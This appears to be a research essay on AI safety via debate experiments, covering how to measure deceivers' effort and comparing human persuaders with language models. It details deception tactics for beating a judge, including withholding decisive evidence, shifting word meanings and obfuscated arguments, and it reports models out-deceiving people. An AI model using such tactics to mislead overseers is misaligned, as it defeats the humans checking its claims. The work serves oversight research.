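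Both sides need skill at argument, which includes choosing evidence, answering objections and working out what the judge finds unclear. In a sample from the two-turn study, raters gave arguments and rebuttals an average quality of more than 7 out of 10, but those for true answers scored higher than those for false ones. The gap could come from weaker evidence, less effort or less skill at lying, but not from hiring worse writers for the dishonest side, because the same writers defended both kinds of answer.

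Wright and colleagues measured skill at lying more directly. Their 51 participants sat in small groups and took turns giving a true or false opinion for about 20 seconds while the others judged whether it was a lie. The researchers scored each speaker with a statistic called *d*′. They took the proportions of the speaker's lies and truths that listeners called lies, converted each to a position on a normal curve, and subtracted the value for truths from the value for lies. A *d*′ of zero means that listeners could not tell the speaker's lies from truths. The researchers also gave listeners a similar score for telling other people's lies from truths.

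Speakers averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so some were much easier to catch than others. People whose lies were hard to detect also tended to be better at detecting lies (*r* = −0.348). Wright and colleagues call this a "deception-general" ability. They found no link between either skill and empathy or intelligence, but only 31 people took the intelligence test, too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship.

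The correlation is modest. It accounts for about 12% of the variation between people, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.57 in absolute value. The published *p* value of 0.006 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.012. The correlation is too weak to justify recruiting deceivers by testing how well they judge. But it suggests that the best liars in a group may also be somewhat better judges than the rest, which matters in an experiment where everyone plays both roles.

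Wright and colleagues also cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo suggesting that a lie's outcome depends more on the liar's skill than on the judge's. If this holds for debate, experimenters should choose deceivers at least as carefully as judges. Judges clearly differed at New York University, where the best two got all 36 of their human debates right between them. Michael and colleagues don't break down results by deceiver in the same way, so a few skilled liars may have accounted for most of the wrong verdicts.

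### Are competitive debaters good liars?

Competitive debating teaches people to defend whichever side they are given, answer an opponent quickly and pay attention to what a judge wants, all of which help a deceiver. It is less clear that it teaches them to conceal a decisive fact, or to invent an innocent explanation for it that will survive several rounds of questions. The dishonest consultant in the Pashkov session, for example, left out the planted invoice, but a more committed liar might have given a harmless reason for the Cubans' arrest.

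Debaters may also be better at the honest role, so recruiting them strengthens both sides. The 84% accuracy in debates therefore doesn't measure how well they lied. Consultancy is more informative because the deceiver works alone, and debaters in that role fooled the judge 40% of the time. But the university experiment had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether people without debating experience would have fooled the judge more or less often.

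The simplest way to find skilled liars is to have candidates lie to practice judges, but this takes many trials. Suppose one candidate fools judges 50% of the time and another 30% of the time. After ten trial consultancies each, the better liar will have fooled judges more often in only about three cases out of four.

### What deceivers learned from feedback

On the feedback forms at New York University, debaters wrote why they thought they had won or lost, and the judge explained the verdict. Deceivers also saw the judge's comments after each round and could use them in their next debate. In the Pashkov debate, for instance, the judge wrote in the last message that the deceiver had not contested any of the other side's evidence.

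Participants met regularly as a group to discuss debates and consultancies that had gone wrong. They discussed a story only after everyone had finished with it, so that nobody would learn the answer to a question they still had to judge. Participants were already experienced in human debate by the time these sessions became regular, so most of the discussion was about consultancy and AI advisers.

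Of the nine published lessons for consultancy, six are for judges alone, two are for both roles, and only one, the advice about flat denial, is for dishonest consultants. The shared advice is to hide frustration and answer questions even when they seem unimportant. Judges learned to request quotations by line number, to sample random passages from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, and to ask for evidence *against* the other answer, since a consultant can't reply that the story contains none.

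This imbalance comes partly from the choice of sessions. If "gone wrong" means that the judge chose the false answer, the group was studying successful lies and asking how a judge might have caught them. Deceivers whose lies had failed got no similar help in improving them. Both roles would have the same chance to improve if the deceivers also reviewed failed lies, in meetings separate from the judges.

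Deceivers also had fairly little practice. The 154 debates and roughly 48 dishonest consultancies, divided among 19 people, come to about eight debates and two or three dishonest consultancies each. Some people will have done many more than others, and the pilots provided extra practice. But the consultancy condition ran only from June to August, so the 40% deception rate probably comes from people who were still learning to be dishonest consultants.

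Writers in the single-turn study received verdicts from a small group of pilot judges, five for each question. Learning from verdicts alone is slow. A writer would need about 340 verdicts on each of two ways of defending false answers to reliably detect a difference between deception rates of 27% and 37% (with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold). With five judges per argument and seven false arguments per story, collecting both sets of verdicts would take about 19 stories, and nobody was assigned more than 26. The writer might have learned more from one judge's sentence explaining why an argument seemed suspicious.

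### Does practice make lies more successful?

The deceivers at New York University learned new tactics, but it's unclear whether their success rate rose. Michael and colleagues don't compare early sessions with late ones, and the judges were improving over the same months.

Wright and colleagues had some participants make 10 statements and others 20, half of them lies, and found no difference in performance. This is weak evidence against a large benefit from repetition alone. The statements were short and spoken, nobody coached the speakers, and comparing the two groups could miss improvement within each person. Wright and colleagues tentatively suggest that skill at deception comes from practice in everyday life.

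None of these studies randomly assigned deceivers to receive practice or feedback. In a consultancy experiment, a random half of the new deceivers could complete several practice sessions, with an explanation from the judge after each, before they face the judges whose decisions are measured. If practice raised the deception rate from 40% to 55%, the experiment would need about 170 dishonest consultancies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times as many as the New York University experiment had in total.

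### Searching for a lie that wins

In OpenAI's debate project, Barnes and colleagues tried to get strong lies by looking for weaknesses in the rules, rather than by hiring deceivers and measuring their average success. They ran debates among themselves and with contractors. When a dishonest strategy worked, they described the problem as precisely as they could, changed the rules to block it, and started again. If a set of rules seemed reliable, they planned to attack it with more debates, harder questions, internal and external red-teaming (asking people to break it on purpose), and a bounty for anyone who succeeded.

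The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes for each debate. The project could end with rules that withstood the most devious strategies anyone could devise, or with a dishonest strategy that reliably won. According to their report on the last two quarters of 2019, the rules still had so many easily found failures that most testing was internal. They planned the outside attacks and the bounty for later.

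This approach gives researchers who play the dishonest side little reason to hold back, because they discover something if they win. It also directs their effort towards finding a strategy that works repeatedly, which is more informative than fifty half-hearted lies. But it doesn't produce a deception rate to compare with 16% or 40%. And if the search finds nothing, how convincing that result is depends on how good the search was. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that rules which survived every human attack might still fail against a superhuman debater.

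In the early debate experiments, the researchers first planned to show transcripts to online workers, but the workers rushed. They then tried very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. These judges still could not reliably find the truth. The difference from the New York University results may be due to the deceivers, but the subject was also harder, because judges had to understand claims about topics such as buoyancy and could not simply check them against quotations from a story.

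### From evasion to obfuscated arguments

At first, the deceivers won by ignoring awkward questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or returning repeatedly to the most persuasive part of their case. They also gained an advantage by choosing how to break a problem down, since true statements can lead to a false answer if the framework is wrong.

Barnes and colleagues responded with a more rigid structure. Each debater makes a few short claims and objects to the other's. The debate then moves to one disputed objection, and the process repeats until the judge has only a narrow claim to decide. This makes it harder for the deceiver to change the subject, but they can still shift the meanings of words.

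They illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose the deceiver says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. The deceiver might count three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true but 5 has been counted twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime left is 7 and the second claim is false. As long as "between" stays vague, the deceiver can adopt whichever meaning avoids the current objection.

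In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the deceiver argued that the iceberg's displacement increased as the air escaped, so water spilled over the side of the tub. The displacement increased only if "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, but the spill followed only if it meant the ice and the air together. An honest debater had 250 characters to explain this shift in meaning, and such explanations did not work reliably. The researchers' solution was cross-examination, which holds debaters to what they meant when they first made a claim.

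A dishonest argument can be hard to rebut even when every word is clear. Barnes played both sides in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, ignoring friction, they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was at fault.

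A long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate became known as an obfuscated argument. To build one for a false statement *F*, a deceiver might pick a statement *A* that neither debater can settle, then claim both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. In formal logic, "*A* implies *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. The deceiver can support each claim with two more in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and an honest debater who guesses which of two claims to attack at every step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

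The structured rules depend on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. In an interview with Filan, Barnes describes one rule under which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater who can locate the mistake will regain those points by exposing it. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is and has to give up points on a guess. The judge can't simply reject any argument that is long and hard to check, because honest arguments can be like that too.

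Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that deceivers can do this. They had written some such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could become good at it with practice. Whether the trick works may also depend on the judge's knowledge. Barnes thought she might suspect an argument about mechanics that took an unusually complicated route, but she would have no such instinct about quantum physics.

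Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their judges could ask questions and see verified quotations, and most disputes about a story need only a few steps of argument, all of which would have made it harder for the strategy to work. It may also be that nobody practised it, since the feedback lessons they published contain nothing like it.

### Practised deceivers train everyone else

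Practice debates train the judge and the honest debater as well as the deceiver. A judge or honest debater who has seen a flat denial exposed will be readier for the next one, so a tactic may stop working soon after deceivers learn it. This effect is probably stronger when the same people rotate through every role, because judges have then told similar lies themselves and deceivers know how the judge will try to catch them.

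Judges can also improve for reasons unrelated to deception. In the single-turn study, where they learned immediately whether each answer was correct, their accuracy rose by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The gain was similar whether or not they saw any arguments, so much of it probably came from familiarity with the task.

Michael and colleagues gave judges immediate feedback to help them improve and to get as close as possible to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant could do better by changing strategy alone. To approach it, everyone should practise together until new tactics stop appearing, which takes a long time. The experiment ran for nearly a year from its pilots to its final results, and the researchers still thought their deceivers might have missed the best strategies.

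To learn how an ordinary user would fare against an expert liar, experimenters should have deceivers practise on one group of judges and then face another group who have never met them. In a debate, the honest debaters need just as much practice as the deceivers, or the result will partly measure the honest debaters' inexperience. Testing the same practised deceivers on both new and experienced judges would show how much of the judges' success depends on having seen these lies before.

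## Checking how hard the deceivers tried

Even if an experimenter pays, trains and instructs deceivers well, some may not try, and the deception rate is a poor way to find out. Suppose the deceivers in one experiment work hard in every debate and win 16% of them. In another, they work hard in half of their debates and win 32% of those, but barely try in the rest and win none. In both experiments, judges are right 84% of the time. But if the second group had tried in every debate and won 32% of them, judges would have been right only 68% of the time. A low deception rate could also mean that the deceivers were unskilled, the judges were good, or the false answers were never plausible.

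A high deception rate doesn't prove effort either. Judges at New York University knew almost nothing about the stories, so if a consultant had refused to provide any information, they would have had to guess and would have been wrong about half the time. Dishonest consultants who argued fooled them only 40% of the time. Judges would probably take a refusal as a sign of lying, so silence might not work this well in practice, but the 40% rate is still weak evidence that the consultants worked hard.

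The experimenter therefore needs an effort check, a measurement of how hard the deceiver worked that doesn't depend on the judge's verdict.

### Time and length

The simplest check is to record how long deceivers spend on each speech. A very short time suggests little effort, but a long one could mean that the deceiver worked hard, found the task difficult, or left the story open while doing something else. More time also doesn't necessarily produce better work. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between how long judges spent on their tasks and how accurate they were, but this may not hold for people writing lies.

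It is more useful to compare the time each person spends on honest and dishonest speeches, which is possible when the same participants give both, as they did at New York University. Since lying is usually harder, someone who spends less time on the dishonest speeches may be neglecting them.

Length is easier to measure because the transcript already contains it. Michael and colleagues report how much of the available space people used in each round:

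| Average per round | Human consultancy | Human debate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of speakers | 1 | 2 |
| Characters used, out of 1,500 | 1,004 | 1,319 |
| Characters of new quotation, out of 500 | 402 | 362 |
| Each speaker's own words, in characters (calculated here) | about 600 | about 480 |

Each consultant wrote about 1,000 characters per round, compared with about 660 for each debater. But consultants had twice the allowance and used 67% of it, while debaters used 88% of theirs. Which group looks more diligent therefore depends on whether you measure effort by the amount written or by the share of the limit used.

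These averages also combine honest and dishonest speakers, but in debate the character limit sets a minimum for the deceivers' average. An honest debater could write at most 750 characters per round. If the two debaters together averaged 1,319, the deceivers must have averaged at least 569, or 76% of their own limit, so they did not usually submit one-line speeches.

The same calculation is much less informative for consultancy. If half of the rounds involved a dishonest consultant, those consultants could have averaged from 508 to 1,500 characters. The range for quotations is narrower. Dishonest consultants must have averaged at least 304 characters of new quotation per round, because honest ones could not have used more than 500.

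Researchers should be able to replace these ranges with exact figures. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) deposited the experiment's data in the university's public archive. The published analysis separates consultancies by whether the consultant defended the true answer, so the team must have recorded who was lying. If the archived files include these assignments along with the speeches, anyone can calculate length and quotation separately for each role, which the paper doesn't report.

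Even exact figures would rule out only the most obvious laziness. The long copied passage in the Pashkov debate would count as effort if effort were measured in characters, although it did nothing to answer the point about the invoice.

In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues found no significant difference in length between arguments for true and false answers. Ten extra words in an argument were associated with a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the share of judges choosing the answer it supported, and each extra quotation with a rise of 4.2 points. A writer who supplied one quotation instead of the permitted three might therefore have lost about eight points. But these are correlations, and writers may have found more to say and quote when their case was stronger.

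### New evidence, unanswered points and concessions

Counting new quotations in each round is one way to check whether a deceiver kept searching the story or just repeated the opening speech. Of the material that people at New York University quoted, only 2% in consultancies and 3% in debates had already appeared in the session.

The number of quotations is a better check on the effort of honest participants than of deceivers. A deceiver can have a good reason to quote very little, because each new passage gives the judge more of the true story. In consultancy, leaving out the decisive passage may be the best way to deceive the judge. A deceiver who quotes a lot might be trying hard but using a poor strategy.

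Researchers could instead test whether deceivers find evidence that the researchers already know about. The single-turn study used easy questions to check its judges in a similar way, but it didn't test its writers this way. To build such a test, researchers would choose some stories with a line that seems to support the false answer when quoted out of context. A deceiver who repeatedly misses such lines probably isn't reading carefully. Both deceivers in the Pashkov sessions would have passed, since they found the line about disturbances near the United States. This test covers only the search for evidence, so a deceiver could pass it and then make no effort to answer objections.

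To check for that, someone who has read the story can list the opponent's main points and mark which ones the deceiver answered. Judges at New York University did a rough version of this after each session, rating how well debaters dealt with their opponents' arguments from 1 (no clash) to 5 (addressed all arguments). Human debaters averaged 2.5, below the middle of the scale, so they seem to have had room to improve. But this figure again covers both honest and dishonest debaters.

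A deceiver may leave a point unanswered because they have given up or because they have no good answer. The timing can help distinguish these when deceivers can see the judge's probabilities, as they could at New York University. If a deceiver answers objections while the judge is undecided, then writes two vague sentences once the judge's probability for the false answer falls to 20%, giving up is a likely explanation. It is less likely if the speeches remain long and the deceiver keeps trying new approaches.

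Outright concessions are easier to spot. *AI Debate Stability: Addressing Self-Defeating Responses* describes AI debaters that admitted or hinted that their assigned answer was wrong, and suggests that this may have made earlier debate results look too optimistic. A person who concedes in this way has not performed the deceiver's role, even if they wrote at length. But a deceiver may also admit a minor point to seem fair, so an experimenter should count only concessions that make the assigned answer hard to defend.

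### Asking the participants

Deceivers know better than anyone whether they tried, but they have reasons to misreport it. A paid participant may exaggerate their effort, and one who has just lost may say they weren't really trying, to protect their pride.

The feedback form at New York University had no question about effort. The closest question was a rating of how effectively each side had used the story's evidence. Both debaters rated both sides, so each deceiver should have a rating from an opponent who had read the same story. That rating is probably more useful than the deceiver's own. Anonymity should have made it easier for participants to be frank, although the form included a question about who they thought the others were.

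However, participants saw the correct answer before filling in the form. A deceiver who has lost may decide in hindsight that the story never offered good evidence for the false answer. The honest debater may reach the same conclusion because they argued against that answer. An experimenter can avoid some of this hindsight by asking deceivers about their effort after their last speech but before the verdict.

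Specific questions are harder to answer with empty reassurance than "How hard did you try?" Experimenters could ask which passage was most dangerous to the deceiver's case, what the deceiver planned to say if it came up, and which other version of the lie they considered, then check the first answer against the story. A deceiver in the Pashkov debate who couldn't name the invoice before the opponent raised it had probably not prepared carefully or had not understood the story. Experimenters would need to ask about the dangerous passage before the debate, which might itself encourage better preparation. They could measure that effect by asking only a random half of the deceivers.

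### Differences between people and over time

When deceivers face similar questions and judges but some often succeed and others almost never do, the gap must come from skill, effort or luck. The most successful deceivers are a better guide than the average to what a determined liar could achieve. But similar success rates don't show that everyone tried hard, because all the deceivers may have been equally half-hearted.

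When each person has only a few debates, their win record depends heavily on luck. If deceivers were all equally good, with about eight debates each and a 16% chance of winning each one, roughly a quarter of them would never win, or about five people out of 19. An experimenter who concluded from those records that the five weren't trying could easily be wrong about all of them.

A deception rate that falls over time is hard to interpret, because deceivers may be getting bored or judges may be getting better. It is more useful to track from session to session how much time each person spends on their speeches, how long the speeches are, and how many points they leave unanswered. If these measures get worse in both roles, the person is probably tired or busy. If they get worse only when the person is lying, the cause is more likely something about the dishonest role, such as discouragement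 after repeated losses.

A deceiver who takes 20 minutes over a speech in March and 12 minutes in June may have learned to work faster. A fall in time is therefore stronger evidence of less effort when independent readers also think the speeches have become worse.

### Rating the lies themselves

The two-turn study has the best direct check of how hard deceivers tried in a published debate experiment. Four of the researchers rated every argument and rebuttal for four randomly chosen stories. After reading the whole story, two of them independently rated each question's arguments from 1 to 10.

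Parrish and colleagues based the rating scale on whether the rater could think of a more convincing or more appropriate argument for the same answer, because they didn't want to penalize writers for having been given the harder side. An unconvincing lie could therefore score 10 if the story contained no material for a better one. The aim was to judge whether writers had made "the best effort they reasonably could" within the limits of the task.

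| | For the true answer | For the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| First arguments, average rating | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Average disagreement between raters | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Rebuttals, average rating | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Average disagreement between raters | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The first arguments came from the earlier single-turn study, so the ratings cover the work of both groups of writers. All four averages are above 7, which makes it unlikely that many of the lies in this sample were careless. The deceivers scored nearly as high as the honest writers on first arguments, but the gap was wider on rebuttals.

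That gap doesn't necessarily mean the deceivers tried less hard. Parrish and colleagues point out that there are more ways to mislead someone about a story than to describe it accurately. A rater is therefore more likely to think of a lie they would have preferred, and to mark the writer down for not choosing it. The raters also disagreed most about the rebuttals for false answers, where a typical pair of ratings might be 6 and 8.

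The ratings have other weaknesses as a check on effort. A rater who can't think of a better lie will give a high score even if a more inventive person could have found one. The scale also allowed for the constraints of the task, and the writers earned modest bonuses for about an hour's work on each story. A lie that was nearly the best anyone could expect under those conditions might still be much worse than one from someone with a whole day and a strong reason to succeed.

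For five questions per story, the raters also recorded whether a much more convincing argument was possible. This is closer to what an experimenter needs to know, because a rating of 7 could mean that the writer had missed a small improvement or a completely different and better lie. But the paper doesn't report how often the raters said yes.

A future experiment could improve on this by hiring raters from outside the research team and not telling them which arguments had succeeded. It could also ask raters to write down the better lie they had in mind. Other people could then judge whether it was better, and raters would find it harder to mark a writer down on a vague feeling that something was missing.

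None of these checks is conclusive, but some patterns favour one explanation over another:

| Warning sign | Most likely reading | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person spends less time on speeches when lying than when honest | Low effort | Vague lies can be quick to write |
| Speeches become short and vague once the judge turns against the deceiver | Surrender | There may be nothing left to argue |
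| The deceiver misses helpful lines that the researchers know about | Careless reading | The deceiver may have chosen another approach |
| The deceiver admits that the assigned answer is wrong | Reluctance, or misunderstood instructions | The remark may have been a slip |
| Speeches are long and well prepared, but raters easily find better lies | Lack of skill | The raters may have had more time |
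| Raters can't find a better lie, and the deceiver still loses | A strong protocol or an implausible false answer | The raters may lack imagination |

### Rearguing lost cases

Ratings only partly solve the problem, described by Michael and colleagues, of spotting a better lie that the deceiver could have told. Raters can think of one, but they still have to guess whether it would have worked. Because they know the whole story, they can't easily imagine judging without it. They might dismiss a lie as clumsy when it would have worked, or think one clever when a single quotation would have refuted it.

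Experimenters can test how hard the deceivers tried, instead of guessing, by having new people argue the same false answers. They randomly select debates that deceivers lost. For each one, they give a new writer the story, the transcript and the judge's explanation of the verdict. They pay the writer well, allow plenty of time, and offer a substantial bonus for success. The writer then defends the false answer before a new judge who has never seen the story.

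If the new deceiver can study the old transcript, the honest debater should be able to as well. Otherwise, a higher deception rate may just be due to unequal preparation. The honest debater should also respond live, because the deceiver could otherwise write a lie that avoids every objection in the old transcript but would fail against a new one.

Some of these cases would go differently the second time even if nobody tried any harder, because a different judge might believe a lie that the first judge rejected. Suppose every dishonest consultancy session has a 40% chance of success. If the researchers rerun only the sessions that failed, about 40% of them will succeed, which would look like a large improvement without a comparison.

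The researchers therefore need to divide the lost cases randomly between two groups of new deceivers. One group gets the improved conditions, and the other gets the original pay, time and information. The honest debaters prepare the same way in both groups, so only the deceivers' conditions differ. The difference between the two deception rates estimates how much better the lies could have been.

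Suppose deceivers in the first group win 25% of the debates that the original deceivers lost, and those in the second group win 10%. The improved conditions would then add 15 percentage points in those debates, which make up 84% of the total. If the conditions make no difference in the other 16%, the overall deception rate would rise by about 13 points, and accuracy would fall from 84% to about 71%.

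This difference reflects the old transcript and the extra time as well as greater effort. To isolate effort, the researchers can give both groups the same transcript and time limit and change only the bonus. They could also invite some of the original deceivers to reargue their lost cases for more money. If those deceivers start winning, they probably had the skill to do better the first time, though they will also have had more time to think about the story. If only the fresh writers win, the original deceivers more likely lacked skill.

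A cheaper version could start with the written arguments from the single-turn study. Parrish and colleagues have released 2,944 arguments, half of them for false answers, together with the judges' decisions. Researchers could select false arguments that none of the three judges had accepted and pay new writers to improve them. The data also include decisions by judges who saw no arguments. If these judges almost never chose a particular false answer, it may have been implausible, but if they often chose it and judges who read the argument did not, the writer is more likely to be at fault. With only three judges per question in each condition, this comparison would be reliable only across many questions. Because nobody can reply in this format, the experiment would show whether better lies existed but not whether they would survive a debate.

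If rearguing produces no better lie, that counts in the judge's favour, especially if several skilled writers tried each case with a real chance of a large bonus. It can't prove that no winning lie exists, because all of the writers may have missed the same one.

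## Comparing paid human deceivers with language models

An experimenter can give a language model a false answer that people failed to defend, instead of hiring new writers to argue for it again. If the model fools more judges than people did under the same conditions, more convincing lies were possible than the ones people told. If it fools fewer, the result is harder to interpret, because the people may have been skilled deceivers or the experimenter may have prompted the model badly.

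Other researchers compare people with models to learn how persuasive the models are. Low human effort distorts their results too, by making the models look better than they should. A finding that AI persuades better than humans therefore depends on who the humans were and what they stood to gain.

### A quiz with paid deceivers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, contains the closest comparison. In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 people in the United States, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Each question had two answers, and the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect one. Quiz takers knew that their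 partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

Everyone received £5 for a session that took 29 minutes on average. The 50 most persuasive people earned another £10, as did the 75 most accurate quiz takers. Each chat lasted two to three minutes, and the researchers asked both sides to write at least two messages.

Persuaders saw the correct answers to two of the three types of question. The third type asked for forecasts, such as whether the stock market would be higher in two weeks. Nobody knew those answers yet, so persuaders saw the recent trend, and the researchers counted the answer that matched that trend as correct when they measured persuasion.

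| | Human persuaders | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers who accepted a true answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Quiz takers who accepted a false answer (deception rate) | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Deception rate without forecasts | 28.2% | 40.0% |
| Accuracy of quiz takers facing a deceiver (70.2% when alone) | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's advantage in deception was 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.9 to 14.8), about three times its advantage when arguing for true answers. The figures that exclude forecasts are the most relevant to debate, because arguing against a trend isn't lying.

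The deception rates also include mistakes that quiz takers would have made anyway. Those who worked alone were wrong about 30% of the time, so human deceivers lowered accuracy by only about 8 percentage points and Claude by about 15.

Liu and colleagues later ran a second study with another model, DeepSeek v3. The model's deception rate was 34.7% on question types used in both studies, compared with 28.2% for people. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first study and the researchers did not randomly assign participants between the two.

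### How hard the human persuaders worked

People wrote an average of 14 words per chat, and Claude wrote 70. Both sent just over two messages per chat, so a typical human message was about seven words long. The short messages might reflect low effort, but people also type slowly and had very little time.

Typing speed can explain only part of the gap. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 21 seconds for 14 words and 105 seconds for 70. In a two-minute chat where the partner also has to read and reply, few people could have written as much as Claude, but most could have written more than 14 words.

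Time pressure probably mattered more, because a deceiver also had to invent something. The rules prohibited web searches, so people had to rely on what they knew, while Claude could draw on vast background knowledge. One false statement in the quiz was that "Luther" was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. In a published example, the human deceiver only said that they had finally learned the answer and that it was true. Claude invented records from a monastery in Erfurt that listed him as "Brother Luther".

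Some people were more inventive. One deceiver claimed that Darwin had sailed on a ship called the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. But these examples are selected, and the published word counts don't separate lies from honest advice, so neither is enough to determine whether people put less effort into lying.

The bonus gave persuaders only a weak reason to try. One in seven won it, and luck strongly influenced who did. A persuader who was assigned seven true answers and three false ones by chance could expect about seven successes, two more than someone with the opposite mix. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores, raising their deception rate by ten percentage points would have increased a persuader's chance of winning from about 14% to 21%, which is worth about 65 pence in expected winnings.

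However, persuaders gave up almost nothing by trying harder. Unlike the writers whom Parrish and colleagues paid by the story, a lazy persuader couldn't finish early, because quiz takers had to stay on each question for at least two minutes. People were also about as persuasive on the last question as on the first, which suggests they didn't get bored.

Some false answers may have been so implausible that they discouraged the human deceivers. One question asked for the best-selling author of all time and offered Agatha Christie or "Jack F. Kennedy". When Liu and colleagues removed 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, the deception rate rose to 40.5% for humans and 50.2% for Claude. The gap between humans and Claude stayed almost the same, so implausible answers don't explain it.

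### Whether longer messages explain the gap

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is explained by a measured feature. Claude's overall advantage, across true and false answers, was about eight percentage points. When the analysis included only word count, it explained an estimated 6.5 of those points, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to 12.2. When the researchers added four other writing features, the estimate fell to 4.8 and was no longer statistically significant.

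These results are compatible with length explaining most of Claude's advantage or none of it. Claude wrote so much more than people did that it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effects of Claude's other differences.

Only the use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" remained significant in the combined analysis, accounting for about 1.4 points. Claude used these words more often than people did. Researchers did not randomly vary length or wording, so both estimates are correlations.

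Claude's advantage in deception also shrank as the quiz went on. The share of people who accepted its false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the share who accepted humans' false answers hardly changed. If the trend was linear, Claude's advantage fell from about 17 points on the first question to about 3 on the last. People who confidently rejected one of Claude's false answers became less willing to believe it afterwards, but rejecting a human's false answer had no such effect.

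In any experiment where a judge meets the same deceiver repeatedly, a confident lie may succeed more often but hurt the liar more when it fails. Comparing Claude with the people on a single question would have made Claude look much better, and a much longer quiz might have shown no difference.

### Better-paid and more skilled people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with a much stronger set of people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which a total of 6,923 people had text conversations with a human or an AI. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

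The researchers first recruited ordinary online workers and gave them a bonus similar to the one in the quiz. They found a more persuasive group by holding a four-round tournament for 1,154 workers and inviting roughly the top tenth. They also hired debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

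| Persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Extra rewards | Preparation | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | Prizes and about £8 per conversation | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Prizes | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points |
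| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Prizes and about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | Prizes and about £10 per conversation | About 8 more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

The prizes were £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 for the four best persuaders in each group. Pay per conversation depended on how the person's results compared with the AI's.

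AI produced a change of about 13 points, more than any of the human groups. Its lead was 8.2 points over the ordinary workers and 4.6 points over the elite debaters. A study that had used only ordinary workers would have reported a lead almost 80% larger than the lead over the debaters.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from money. The groups also differed in skill, practice and preparation, and the canvassers had by far the highest hourly pay but did worse than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomize pay within groups, so their results show that the choice of people matters a great deal, but not what a larger bonus would do for people already hired.

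Nobody in the study had to argue for a falsehood, because the policy positions were matters of opinion and the fourth experiment asked people to give money to a real charity, Save the Children. The study therefore provides evidence about motivated persuasion, but little about how well champions or canvassers would defend an answer they knew to be false.

Persuaders could still make inaccurate claims, and listeners rarely noticed. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how strongly the listener felt the persuader had lied (*r* = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. This suggests that a false claim may do a persuader little harm when nobody is there to refute it, as is the case for a dishonest consultant.

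### Giving the model human limits

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the effect of message length and speed. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a second version, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and response time. It then did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

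This is much stronger evidence than the mediation analysis of the quiz, because the researchers changed the AI's output. They restricted length and speed together, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two. The restricted AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage, but they did not vary that number separately.

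Confident wording did not seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI used words such as "absolutely" less often than people did, and its lead did not shrink after accounting for this. The different result in the quiz may come from differences in the models, prompts or subject matter.

The debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, including time to read and think. At that pace, a 14-word chat would take about 25 seconds, so the quiz persuaders probably could have written more, even allowing for their partners' turns. The debaters were working hard and still couldn't match an unrestricted model. Some of their disadvantage came from the chat software, which didn't let them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

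In a debate experiment, the fairer comparison is often with an AI held to the same limits as the human debaters. Debaters at New York University had 750 characters per turn and could spend hours on each one, so people had time to think and a model could not win by producing more text. If a model still fooled more judges under those rules, the experimenter could conclude that it was possible to write better lies of the same length. Without a length limit, the model might have overwhelmed the judge with more claims than any human deceiver had time to type.

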